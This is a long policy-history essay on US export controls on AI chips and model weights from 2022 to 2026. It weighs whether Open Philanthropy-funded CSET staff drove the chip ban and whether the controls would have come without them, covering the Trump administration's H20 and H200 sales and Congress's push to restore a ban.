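The rule also restricted the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more, the same threshold as in Biden's 2023 order. Training such a model may take months and thousands of chips, but anyone who copies its weights has the trained model, so a country could get around a chip ban by obtaining weights. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Expanding Controls on Export, Reexport and Transfer* (2025) described the rule as a response to a growing threat from the spread of both chips and advanced models.

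BIS also applied the foreign direct product rule to the weights. In effect, it treated a data centre of American chips as a factory and a trained model as its product. If a Malaysian company trained a large enough closed model on Nvidia chips, it would need American permission to send the weights to many countries, even if it had fine-tuned them afterwards. American and allied companies could keep their own weights in most other countries, but only in data centres that met security requirements.

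Christopher Kanan, an AI researcher at the University of Rochester, objected to the compute figure in a public comment, arguing that it was based on the false assumption that a larger model must be more dangerous. BIS could adjust the figure, but that would not answer his objection, because it would still be using training compute to judge how dangerous a model is.

A White House fact sheet from the same day listed weapons of mass destruction, cyber operations and mass surveillance, the same harms as in the memory rule. But the weight control left out open models, whose developers publish the weights. That is a strange exception for a policy meant to keep dangerous models from amateurs, who can download an open model but would have to steal a closed one. One explanation is that export law generally does not cover published information. The exception also makes sense if officials mainly wanted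 to stop China from acquiring the best American models.

A second rule that week was about enforcement. TSMC had discovered that a chip it made for a Chinese designer was in a Huawei AI processor. BIS told contract chipmakers to presume that advanced processors were restricted AI chips unless the customer or the packaging company showed otherwise.

### The Trump administration's reasons

In *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), the law firm Gibson Dunn noted that Biden's Diffusion Rule came from "a broad interagency process" and expected the policy concerns behind it to keep motivating officials under Trump.

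In May 2025, shortly before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It planned to rescind the rule formally and replace it later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS objected that the rule would have burdened American companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by putting them in the second tier, but it did not argue that China should have the chips.

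In January 2026 BIS also relaxed the rule on sales to China itself, agreeing to consider applications for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of refusing nearly all of them. Sellers had to show that the exports would not cause shortages for American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. The shortage condition protects American buyers' access to chips, an industrial concern that played little part in the 2022 preamble.

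### Sullivan's lead

Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, gave a broader reason for export controls three weeks before the first rule came out. He said that computing, biotechnology and clean energy technologies would matter most in the coming decade. He called for the largest possible lead on the grounds that advanced chips are fundamentally important.

If the aim is the largest possible lead, any chip that helps China catch up is a problem, even one that a Chinese internet company uses for shopping recommendations. The government doesn't have to show that the chip will help to design a missile. Sullivan linked technological leadership to economic growth as well as security. He also said that the controls on Russia had shown how export restrictions could "impose costs on adversaries", which is a much more aggressive purpose than keeping American parts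 out of weapons.

Chhabra treated the speech as a statement of policy. A week before the chip rule, he was asked at Brookings (2022) how the administration thought about technology competition, and he began his answer with Sullivan's strategy.

In the 2022 preamble, BIS gave the narrower reason of keeping chips from certain uses. Sullivan had treated American technological leadership as the reason for having controls, but BIS brought it up in the 2023 rule to explain why the controls should not be too broad. BIS feared that if American companies lost too many sales, the controls could weaken the leadership that national security depended on.

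Sullivan could have raised AI accidents in his speech, since a speech doesn't have to fit the grounds listed in the 2018 Act. He mentioned AI as a source of scientific discovery, economic growth and military power. His speech is therefore better evidence than the preamble that rivalry with China was the administration's main reason, although his audience was already concerned about that rivalry. His host, the Special Competitive Studies Project, was a group Schmidt had founded to continue NSCAI's work.

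### Why a preamble is weak evidence of motive

The 2018 Act limits the reasons BIS can give. It allows controls on goods that would add significantly to another country's military potential, spread weapons of mass destruction, or undermine American foreign policy, including the protection of human rights. In the 2024 memory rule, BIS cited the provisions on military potential and human rights by number. An official who wanted the controls because of AI risk, or simply to keep American companies ahead, would have had to present them as a response to one of these dangers.

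Foreign governments were a more important audience for the preambles than the courts. Agency lawyers usually draft preambles with lawsuits in mind, but the Act exempts most export controls from the ordinary procedures for challenging a regulation in court. China brought a case against the chip controls at the World Trade Organization in December 2022, and the United States replied that they were a matter of national security. Admitting a commercial aim would have undermined that defence. It would also have made it harder to persuade Japan and the Netherlands to cooperate, since their governments already had reason to suspect that Washington wanted to help its own companies. In the 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security promised to replace its chip controls with joint ones if the allies adopted them.

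Preambles also combine the reasons of several departments. In 2022, the Defense Department worried about China's army, while some White House officials were thinking about general AI. Both could support the same text if it included something each cared about. A list of harms does not show which one was decisive, or whether the official who pushed hardest for the rule had a reason that isn't listed. When BIS asked for advice on cloud computing, CSET replied that the 2023 rule had several objectives, each needing a different kind of regulation.

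BIS's silence about loss of control is therefore weak evidence that nobody involved was worried about it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that BIS would leave the subject out 90 percent of the time if fear of losing control had motivated important officials, and 100 percent of the time if it had not. Someone who thought there was a 50 percent chance that it motivated them should lower that only to about 47 percent after reading the preambles.

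### Which ideas officials expected to persuade

The preambles are better evidence of what officials thought their audience would accept than of why they acted. In October 2022, officials cited nuclear weapons, missiles and surveillance, concerns that companies, allies and Congress already understood. A year later, they could write about frontier models and expect readers to understand. ChatGPT had come out by then, and both AI companies and governance researchers had been using the word "frontier" since the summer of 2023. BIS could have taken the term from either group.

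BIS banned the sale of the best AI chips to China before it wrote about frontier models in a chip rule, so the later language is not evidence that AI risk researchers caused the ban. Some officials already believed in scaling in 2022, according to Carnegie's interviews, but BIS did not publicly use that belief to justify the rule.

The 2022 and 2023 rules set limits on chips, much as Cold War controls had limited computer speed. The Diffusion Rule added a limit on the amount of computing used to train a model, a measure that AI governance researchers had been promoting as a basis for regulation. Military arguments alone would not have led BIS to set the threshold for a model's export licence at 10^26 operations. That number and the memory rule's warning about non-experts both first appeared in Biden's 2023 order, so whoever wrote those parts of the order also influenced the later chip rules.

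## Donor money and staff placements as evidence of influence

Several officials who worked on the 2022 chip controls came to the White House from CSET, which got almost all its money from Open Philanthropy. Critics on the left and right have concluded that a donor worried about AI catastrophe in effect bought the policy.

There is a reasonable case that donor money and staff placements influenced US policy. Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy funded the launch of CSET in January 2019, and its *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* lists preparing staff "for key roles within the policy community" among the centre's goals. In 2021 Matheny went to the White House and hired Buchanan from CSET, and Chhabra and Khan also joined the administration. CSET announced that year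 that its former staff were working for the National Security Council and the White House science office.

Moskovitz may also have had a financial interest in chip controls. In 2021 he invested in Anthropic, which later campaigned for strict controls, and these hold back its Chinese competitors. Luke Muehlhauser, who handled the CSET grant for Open Philanthropy, was on Anthropic's board by 2023.

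A donor can influence policy without giving orders, by picking a neglected subject and paying people to study it until they are the leading experts. An administration that wants to act on the subject will then hire them and rely on their description of the problem. The claim of influence could therefore be true even if Open Philanthropy never told CSET what to write. It depends on whether the money changed who was in government, and whether those people changed what the government did.

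### The grants and their dates

After the five-year launch grant of $55 million, Open Philanthropy gave CSET $8 million in January 2021. *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*, from Good Ventures, the couple's own foundation, records another $38.9 million. CSET had smaller donors too. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* lists $2 million for the CyberAI programme, which Buchanan directed.

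| Date | Grant | Amount | Stage of the chip controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | CSET, launch | $55 million | two years before Biden took office |
| November 2019 | CSET's CyberAI programme (Hewlett) | $2 million | before CSET's 2020 papers on chips |
| January 2021 | CSET, general support | $8 million | Biden taking office |
| August 2021 | CSET, general support | $38.9 million | White House strategy written |
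| January 2022 | first group of policy fellows | $2.9 million | initial plan ready |
| April 2023 | RAND, emerging technology | $5.5 million | six months after the first rule |
| May 2023 | RAND, biosecurity | $10 million | seven months after the first rule |
| October 2023 | RAND, emerging technology | $10.5 million | month of the second rule |

The Washington Examiner wrote that CSET received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. The grants in Open Philanthropy's own records total about $102 million, but CSET was to spend most of that over several years. If CSET spent the launch grant evenly, it spent only about $22 million of it in 2019 and 2020, when Matheny, Flynn, Khan and Chhabra wrote their main proposals on chips. That money also paid for research on many other subjects.

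The August 2021 grant came after Matheny had left for the White House, so it cannot explain his appointment or the earlier papers. In 2019 Open Philanthropy had written that it would need to reconsider its support for CSET if Matheny left, yet within months of his departure it gave the centre the second-largest grant in the table. Open Philanthropy evidently approved of how the centre had developed, and may have counted the centre's alumni in government as a success.

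All the RAND grants in the table came after the October 2022 rule. Matheny, by then RAND's chief executive, could spend the first as he chose (Good Ventures, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*), and he used it for a training programme and a research fund. He also had discretion over the third (Open Philanthropy, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*).

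RAND may have influenced the 2023 revision of the chip rule. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Matheny, RAND's chief executive, told an internal meeting that October that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls". His statement is more direct evidence of influence than anything in the grant records. But "informed" could mean that RAND supplied a technical limit, or only that officials read its work, and a chief executive has reason to tell staff that their work matters. The ban on the best chips had also been in place for a year by then.

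### Critics who disagree about what the money bought

Davis thinks the money bought hostility to China, and he cites jobs and publications as well as grants. In Jacobin, he argued that White House officials in a position to write the controls had already written extensively, as CSET members and alumni, about using export rules to slow China's AI. This fairly describes their proposals on chipmaking equipment, but it fits the chip ban poorly because the same papers favoured continued chip sales.

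In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI fellows in Senate offices and federal agencies (*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*). Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told him that the fellows' focus on human extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and privacy. She also feared that licences for advanced AI, which several people in the network supported, would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from smaller competitors. The dispute was about domestic AI legislation, not export controls.

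Senator Cruz used Bordelon's reporting against Biden's 2023 order on AI. In a Senate Commerce Committee (2024) letter to Raimondo, he cited a New York Post report that Moskovitz was paying the salaries of fellows at the National Security Council and the departments of Defense and Commerce. Cruz concluded that large technology companies were "influencing the Biden administration's AI policy from the inside". His conclusion treats Moskovitz, an investor in one AI start-up, as if he represented the whole industry. It fails for the chip controls, because Nvidia, the company with the most to lose from them, opposed them.

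The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries* shows that Cruz sent similar letters to three other agencies. In September he asked Matheny to identify everyone at RAND who had worked with or for the federal government, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024). Later that year he asked the Justice Department to investigate whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British non-profit, should have registered as a foreign agent, according to the committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024). Because these letters request information and investigation, they are good evidence of what Cruz suspected but much weaker evidence that it happened.

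By September 2026, the Trump administration was making this charge too. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reported that David Sacks, an adviser to the president, was calling groups linked to effective altruism part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Officials argued that such groups would make the United States fall behind China. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, described the attacks as an attempt to discredit fears about AI before they led to legislation.

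Davis blames effective altruists for an arms race with China, while Trump's officials accuse them of wanting the US to lose it. Both may be right about some people, since Open Philanthropy's grantees disagreed among themselves. This disagreement makes it harder to treat the chip controls as Open Philanthropy's own programme.

### Buchanan's salary and Anthropic's interest

The Washington Examiner applied Cruz's argument to the chip controls in April 2026, using documents obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The documents show that Matheny hired Buchanan through the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow staff from universities and non-profits. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed it monthly.

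Taxpayers covered Buchanan's pay through the reimbursement, whereas Cruz had complained that outside organisations were giving the government free staff. The documents do not show what Buchanan did about chips. On that point, the Washington Examiner relied on the news site Semafor, which had called him "one of the key architects" of the controls.

The dates weaken its suggestion of a conflict of interest. Matheny and his colleagues began writing about chip exports in January 2019, about two years before Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, so a wish to protect that investment cannot have started the work, though it could have given Moskovitz a reason to keep funding it. He told Politico in 2023 that any returns would go to his philanthropy, and in 2025 he transferred the stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity.

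The Examiner also wrote that the Trump administration "ultimately rescinded the rule restricting chip exports". It seems to have confused the January 2025 Diffusion Rule, which Trump's officials dropped, with the chip controls as a whole. The 2022 controls stayed in force. The administration tightened them in April 2025, as Semafor's *Debatable* (2025) noted, and allowed sales of the H20 again that summer.

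This error about dates matters because if Trump had abolished the controls, they would look like the private project of one administration's advisers. His administration was openly hostile to effective altruism but kept a weakened version of them. Even the Diffusion Rule had supporters in both parties, according to Semafor's *Uncommon bonds*.

Buchanan replied that he had followed all the ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He pointed out that Trump had also used the 1970 Act to hire AI experts. This is a good answer to the charge that Open Philanthropy was giving him instructions. It doesn't address the subtler charge that he brought along ideas a donor had paid him to develop, which an official can do while remaining loyal to the president.

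### Donors who pay people they already agree with

Donors usually look for people who share their views, as the Examiner itself acknowledged. Open Philanthropy chose Matheny partly because it considered him unusually attentive to the risks of new technology. Four years later it gave RAND money to spend at his discretion, and said it had been impressed by his work in the intelligence community, at CSET and in the White House. Open Philanthropy was backing Matheny for qualities he already had, so its money is unlikely to have given him his opinions.

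Several of his first colleagues had long careers in security. Besides Hannas, the former CIA analyst, the founding team included Michael Sulmeyer, who had worked on cyber policy and arms control at the Pentagon, and Jamie Baker, a former National Security Council lawyer and military appeals judge. People with these backgrounds did not need Open Philanthropy to persuade them that China mattered. Mike Levine, a spokesman for the donor, told Bordelon that many of its grantees "don't particularly share our concerns around catastrophic risks".

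Open Philanthropy's reasons for the launch grant are the best evidence that it did not direct the policy. It complained that national security officials often focused too much on technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents. It feared that pursuing superiority single-mindedly could make accidents and arms races more likely. It also worried that CSET might draw attention to AI too early and cause harmful regulation.

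Biden's officials then defended the chip controls as a way to get the largest possible lead over China. A donor worried about accidents could still support that goal if it expected the leading country to use its lead to move carefully. But a reader of the grant's justification in 2019 would not have predicted a ban on selling chips to China.

RAND's Sella Nevo gave a different answer to the charge, telling VentureBeat in December 2023 that effective altruists had until recently been one of the main groups working on AI safety and security, so anyone with long experience in the field had probably dealt with them. If he is right, a link to the movement is weak evidence of why a particular expert gave particular advice. But his answer also partly supports the critics, because it implies that one movement had supplied a large share of the people a government could consult.

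Donors can change policy even when they fund people who already agree with them. Suppose two researchers hold opposite views on chip exports, and a donor pays only one of them to work on the subject for two years. Neither changes their mind, but only the funded researcher has detailed advice ready when officials need it.

### Fellows who arrived after the plan

Open Philanthropy's fellowship programme placed people in Washington more directly. It began with a $2.9 million grant, which Open Philanthropy recorded in January 2022. A new non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, took over the programme that year. Horizon's co-founder had worked at CSET, and Matheny once sat on Horizon's advisory board. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation gave Horizon a further $11.8 million in 2023.

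These fellows could have had almost no influence on the 2022 rule. Open Philanthropy's call for applications offered placements of six or 12 months, starting in early or mid-2022, and was open to entry-level candidates. By then the White House already had its initial plan. Of the 15 fellows Open Philanthropy lists, ten went to think tanks and other non-profits, two to the Senate and three to federal agencies. None went to BIS or the National Security Council. One joined the Pentagon's policy office, and the Pentagon took part in the argument over the controls, but a newcomer on a short placement is unlikely to have written them.

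Later fellows had work closer to export policy. One, a data scientist at BIS, studied whether export controls could reduce combined AI and biological risks. Another worked at the House Foreign Affairs Committee on "supporting export controls". Both received offers to continue in government. A third worked for the Republican senator Jim Banks, who in 2025 introduced the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. Banks's office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill.

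The fellowships may therefore have done more to maintain and extend the controls than to create them. Horizon replies that it takes no policy positions, that host offices direct the fellows' work, and that it does not screen applicants for their views on AI risk. However, in an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", but added that it did not expect any particular worldview. The Examiner counted nine fellows who had worked in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Cruz's own committee hosted a fellow and, according to Bordelon, later hired its AI fellow full-time.

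Tim Stretton, of the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, argues that fellows should not work on laws in which their funders have an interest. That rule is reasonable even if no fellow has ever changed a bill, but breaking it shows only that influence was possible.

### Effective altruists and the credit

Many effective altruists seem to have learned of the October 2022 controls from the news. In online discussions that month, they were surprised by how strong the rules were and disagreed about whether to be pleased. This suggests that the movement had no broad campaign for a chip ban. The discussions are weaker evidence about the few specialists in government, who were keeping their plan secret.

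Supporters hoped the controls would slow Chinese companies and leave the lead with American and British developers, who at least said they worried about extinction. Others thought the United States was giving up leverage, because it could not offer chips in exchange for safety commitments after refusing to sell them. They also feared that China would respond by investing more in AI, and that cutting trade would make a war over Taiwan more likely. Some doubted that China's government cared less about catastrophic risk than the American government did. In 2019, an AI institute in Beijing had published principles that called for research on long-term risks and warned against a "malicious AI race".

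Davis's articles made the disagreement more awkward, because anyone who wanted the movement to take credit for the controls also had to accept some blame for worse relations with China. Effective altruists disagreed about whether harm done in the name of AI risk should count against the movement even when the people responsible had never joined it.

Accounts of the network's size thus tend to depend on whether the speaker wants to praise, attack or defend it. Scott Alexander had reason to list many achievements, Davis had reason to list many culprits, and CSET had to show its donor that the grants had accomplished something. Agreement among such people that the researchers were influential is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears.

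### Available staff and a willing president

The money best explains who was ready to work on chips in 2021. Few people in government understood both AI and the chip supply chain, and Open Philanthropy had been paying several people to study both. A former Commerce official told The Wire China that Chhabra "knew exactly what he was doing the day he got in". WIRED observed that scholars with a new idea often join governments but rarely see it become policy so quickly. Without CSET, the White House would probably have taken longer to find such people, or hired people with less detailed plans.

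Even the staffing did not depend on one donor. McGuire came from NSCAI, which Congress created, and his work on the 2022 rule is as well documented as Chhabra's.

Grants to think tanks explain much less about why Biden overruled the Treasury, and no published account connects his decision to a donor. Estevez, whose department had to issue the rule, told WIRED that he and Chhabra "argued all the time" but that "moving in the same direction was not the issue". Estevez knew that military planners would rather face a China with weaker technology, whether or not AI was about to transform war.

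Companies with far more at stake than Open Philanthropy failed to change that direction. China supplied 21 percent of Nvidia's revenue in 2022. A former Commerce official told The Wire China that Nvidia "wanted no line to be drawn". The official thought the company might have done better by arguing about where to draw it. The American equipment makers did roughly that, cooperating enough to persuade many officials that narrow rules would work, and they kept selling a great deal to China.

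## Would the chip controls have come anyway?

Suppose Open Philanthropy had never funded CSET, and Matheny, Chhabra, Buchanan and Khan had spent 2021 in other jobs. Biden would still have been president, Sullivan would still have run the National Security Council (NSC), and somebody else would have held Chhabra's post. McGuire, who came from NSCAI, might well have worked at the NSC too. The comparison is therefore with an administration that had the same aims towards China but fewer people who arrived knowing what to do about chips.

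That administration would very probably have restricted chipmaking equipment. It is much harder to say whether it would have banned AI chips, because few people were publicly asking for that before 2022.

### Chipmaking equipment

American officials had been pressing the Netherlands over ASML's machines since 2018, and Biden's team already had instructions to work on chipmaking equipment before it took office. According to Rasser and Wolf, White House officials were discussing equipment with The Hague and Tokyo from Biden's inauguration. The new staff therefore had little time to persuade their superiors to take up the issue. The allies had also accepted controls on EUV machines for years, so Washington was asking them to extend an existing policy.

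Without the CSET group, the equipment controls might have come later or covered less. The Dutch government did not accept the American limit of 16 or 14 nanometres, and Rasser and Wolf thought Tokyo Electron and the Dutch company ASM International could build substitutes for the restricted American tools within months. A more cautious team could have decided to wait for the allies. The talks were slow before October 2022 and sped up only after the United States acted alone, so such a team might have waited through much of 2023.

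It might also have left out the limits on American workers, which Rasser and Wolf call novel and did not expect the allies to copy. ASML and Naura, a Beijing equipment company, responded to those limits soon after the announcement by taking American staff off servicing and research.

The second Trump administration kept tightening the equipment controls after the group had left government. Trump's AI plan, published in July 2025, recommended new restrictions on the components of chipmaking machines, as The Wire China reported. On 29 August, Commerce issued a rule requiring Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix to get individual licences to ship equipment to their own Chinese subsidiaries, in the same month that Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell a restricted chip in China. This is good evidence that the equipment controls did not depend on the people who wrote them.

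### Reasons to expect a chip ban without them

By 2021 the Huawei rule had given the government the legal tool it needed, and the departments of Defense, State and Energy wanted broad controls. Both parties in Congress welcomed the ban when it came. In a 2023 review, Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused BIS of "too often" putting the commercial interests of individual companies before national security. Because the review came after the rule, it is better evidence that Congress would have supported a ban than that it would have demanded one in 2022, when most members had never had to think about the product.

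Then there is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released less than eight weeks after the October rule. Within months, nobody in government needed a specialist to explain that AI mattered. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace describes one result. In August 2023 Biden ordered the Treasury, which had led the opposition to broad chip controls, to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum technology. An administration that stopped an American fund from investing in a Chinese AI company would have struggled to explain why Nvidia could sell the same company ten thousand H100s. (The example is not a clean one, since Chhabra's team was still in the White House when Biden signed that order.)

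The actual team published the rule about 15 months after its strategy was approved and more than a year and a half after the inauguration. If a new team had started from nothing in January 2023 and also taken more than a year and a half, it would have finished in the second half of 2024. It could have acted sooner by writing to the manufacturer, as the administration did when it wrote to Nvidia about the A100 and H100 six weeks before the rule came out.

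### Reasons to doubt it

In 2021 an AI chip was an ordinary commercial product. Rasser and Wolf point out that no other country controlled exports of the GPUs in question, because so many civilian companies used them. CSET's own papers recommended selling them. Doug O'Laughlin, who runs the chip consultancy SemiAnalysis, told The Wire China that one of the biggest surprises of the October rule was that American companies would not be selling AI chips to China "at all". If people who followed the industry for a living were surprised, probably no large group of officials was already working towards the same idea.

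An intelligent official could also have decided to wait. Rasser and Wolf discuss an argument for waiting. The computing power used in a leading model's final training run was doubling about every ten months. If that continued for two years, it would grow roughly fivefold (2^2.4 ≈ 5.3), and a threat to cut China off would carry more weight in 2024 than in 2022. They rejected the argument because nobody can forecast another country's technology well, and because researchers were working on methods that need less computing power. The Treasury believed something similar about future leverage, and it might have won against a weaker opponent inside the White House.

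The strongest evidence that the ban was not inevitable comes from 2023. ChatGPT was already widely used and the ban had been in force for months, yet Raimondo's Commerce Department still argued for allowing a chip close to the A800. So officials who knew that AI mattered could still favor a looser limit. Without Chhabra's directorate, the departments that overruled Commerce would still have objected, but nobody in the White House would have been responsible for keeping them united, and they might have compromised on something like the A800.

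Nvidia would also have been better prepared to oppose a later ban. The 2022 rule surprised the company, but after ChatGPT it would have been watching for one. It would also have had more to lose, since its revenue in China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024 even with the controls in place. ChatGPT gave officials who wanted a ban more reason to pursue it, but it also increased the revenue Nvidia stood to lose, so waiting would not obviously have made a ban easier to adopt.

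### The H20 and the 15 percent deal

The group's members were out of government by early 2025, so the second Trump administration is a partial test of whether other people would have supported the chip ban.

The Trump administration began by going further than Biden's had. In April 2025 it stopped sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fit under Biden's 2023 limits. A Trump official told The Wire China that "we still controlled a chip that was previously uncontrolled". Former Biden officials replied that they would eventually have controlled it too. Still, officials with no stake in Biden's rules decided that China should not have a chip those rules allowed.

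Three months later, according to Becher in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments. In August Trump agreed to let Nvidia and its rival AMD sell such chips in return for 15 percent of the revenue. He called the H20 "obsolete", a word two analysts thought sounded much like Nvidia's private talking points. Later that month, officials had still not written the 15 percent into any rule, and BIS had licensed some H20 sales that Nvidia could make without paying it.

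The administration treated another chip control the same way. In May 2025 it restricted exports of chip-design software because China was holding back rare earths, and it lifted the restriction in July after China resumed some sales. Matt Axelrod, who ran export enforcement at BIS under Biden, told The Wire China that the United States had always denied using export controls for economic leverage. The H20 and software decisions imply that an administration without the original group would readily restrict chip technology, but would also trade the restrictions away. Keeping a ban out of negotiations seems to require officials who believe in it for its own sake.

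Trump also removed most of the staff who might have argued for that. In April he fired David Feith, his own appointee to Chhabra's old post, after a meeting with the far-right activist Laura Loomer. The White House later closed the technology directorate and replaced it with a supply-chain team. BIS lost at least 30 percent of the employees who handled export policy and licences. One former official compared the result to trying to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons "with no physicists".

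The president who dismissed the technical staff also wanted a trade deal with China, so their departure and the weakening of the chip ban may have had the same cause. That means the episode is not a clean test of the staff's influence. What BIS did next fits a shared cause better than a loss of expertise. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, from three people with knowledge of the matter, that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to approve sales faster, which a shortage of experts would not explain.

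### The H200

In December 2025 Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has the same processing score as the H100, 15,824, and more memory. That score is more than three times the 2022 limit and nearly seven times the H20's. In 2022 officials had hurried to act before Chinese companies could buy the H100.

The decision followed a summit with Xi and months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. The government's share this time was 25 percent. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) explains that TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so they passed through the United States on the way to China, and the government collected its share as a tariff on entry. BIS moved to case-by-case licensing in January 2026.

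The House Foreign Affairs Committee released the licence records in November 2026. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips to China. BIS had approved 879,868 of them between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). That is more than 17 times the national limit that Biden's abandoned Diffusion Rule would have set for a country such as India through 2027.

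About 30 percent of the approved chips were for companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, including Tencent and Alibaba, though the Pentagon listed some of these companies only after BIS had cleared them. McGuire called this "astonishing" and questioned whether Commerce had done any serious security review. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, thought the same records suggested that the department did not approve everything, since BIS had approved only about one chip in four.

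Few of the chips reached China, mainly because Beijing restricted imports. Kessler told Congress in July that exports so far had been "minimal". James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August, under import licences that China issued one at a time. By November, around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld permission for large imports, and several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them without saying why.

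So the ban that Biden's officials designed lasted less than a year under a president who did not share their reasons for it, but part of it survived. In 2025 Trump had suggested selling a weakened B300 with 30 to 50 percent less performance. Lennart Heim, then at RAND, calculated that even at half strength it would outperform the H100. Trump instead allowed sales of the older H200, and Nvidia still could not sell its Blackwell chips or the Vera Rubin chips that followed them.

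By late 2026 China could therefore buy chips two generations behind Nvidia's best, a lag similar to the one the US used to maintain and Sullivan had declared inadequate. This may suggest what a Biden administration without the CSET group would have done. Officials who see chips as one sensitive technology among many tend to look for a safe lag, which still allows a lot of sales.

Beijing's refusal to buy may also count against the old argument that sales would keep China dependent. Chhabra had predicted that China would push American suppliers out as soon as it could, and in 2026 it refused chips its own companies wanted. But by then, four years of American controls had given Beijing a strong reason not to rely on Nvidia. Nobody knows whether it would have refused the same chips if Washington had never cut off the supply.

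### Congress against the president

The H200 sales angered members of both parties. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) describes a July 2026 hearing where the Democrat Gregory Meeks said that Trump had turned export controls into "a bargaining chip". Meeks complained that Commerce had added no Chinese companies to a control list since October 2025, the longest such gap in more than a decade. The Republican Bill Huizenga, who was angrier, asked why Commerce's guidance seemed to let Chinese companies keep Blackwell chips they had obtained through smuggling or loopholes, and called Kessler's answers "unacceptable".

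Congress then began to write a ban of its own. In July, Republican Senator Jim Banks got his AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's annual defence bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the Act needed, agreed to attach it and two other export bills to the final version. The Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Congress had not yet voted on the final bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

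The executive branch was shifting as well. In November 2026 the Treasury and the NSC wrote a rule limiting Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad, so the Treasury's position, which had been opposition in 2022, could evidently change. A different Treasury secretary or another year of AI progress might have changed it without CSET's help.

The chip ban has support well beyond the people who designed it. Republican lawmakers were willing to restrict a Republican president's policy against the wishes of a very rich company. But their pressure was not independent of the original network. Banks's office had hosted a fellow from the programme that Open Philanthropy started. Chhabra was at Anthropic, which campaigned for strict controls, and McGuire and Khan kept commenting in the press.

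Concern about AI risk had also become part of the public case for controls. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes a dispute over AI systems that help build their successors. Anthropic and many China hawks think these systems could soon give the leading country a decisive advantage. Some of them also think the systems are dangerous enough that American companies should slow down, but that the United States can risk doing so only if China slows down too. Huang's side calls such systems a normal step in AI development and says tighter controls would speed up China's own chipmaking.

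Rhodium expects Trump to end up somewhere between the two camps. It estimates that strict enforcement, including withdrawing H200 licences, would raise US computing power in 2027 from 6 times China's total to 12 times.

### Why the test is imperfect

Trump is the largest problem with using these two years to test how much the original group mattered. He was willing to allow sales of the H20 and H200 to China as part of a wider bargain with Xi and Huang. Even without Chhabra in his administration, Biden would have wanted to compete hard with China on technology. The reversals of 2025 therefore probably make the original group look more important than it was.

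Other differences make it look less important. By 2025 officials in Washington widely recognized that there was an AI race, whereas in 2021 somebody had to persuade the heads of several departments that chips for training language models deserved their attention. Trump's officials also only had to extend existing limits to restrict the H20, and BIS had already written those limits, tested them on Nvidia and defended them to allies. Tightening an existing rule takes far less conviction than proposing a new one that would cost Nvidia, the leading US chip designer, its best sales in China.

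The years 2025 and 2026 therefore say more about whether a ban would last than about whether anyone else would have started one.

### An estimate of the delay

One way to make the disagreement precise is to put numbers on it. Define a similar chip ban as a rule under which BIS normally refuses to license chips at the A100's level or better for any buyer in China. Now suppose, without the CSET group, a 20 percent chance that such a ban still arrives in 2022, 35 percent for 2023, 20 percent for 2024, and 25 percent for never, meaning not by the end of 2026. (For simplicity, this leaves out a ban that first arrives in 2025 or 2026.)

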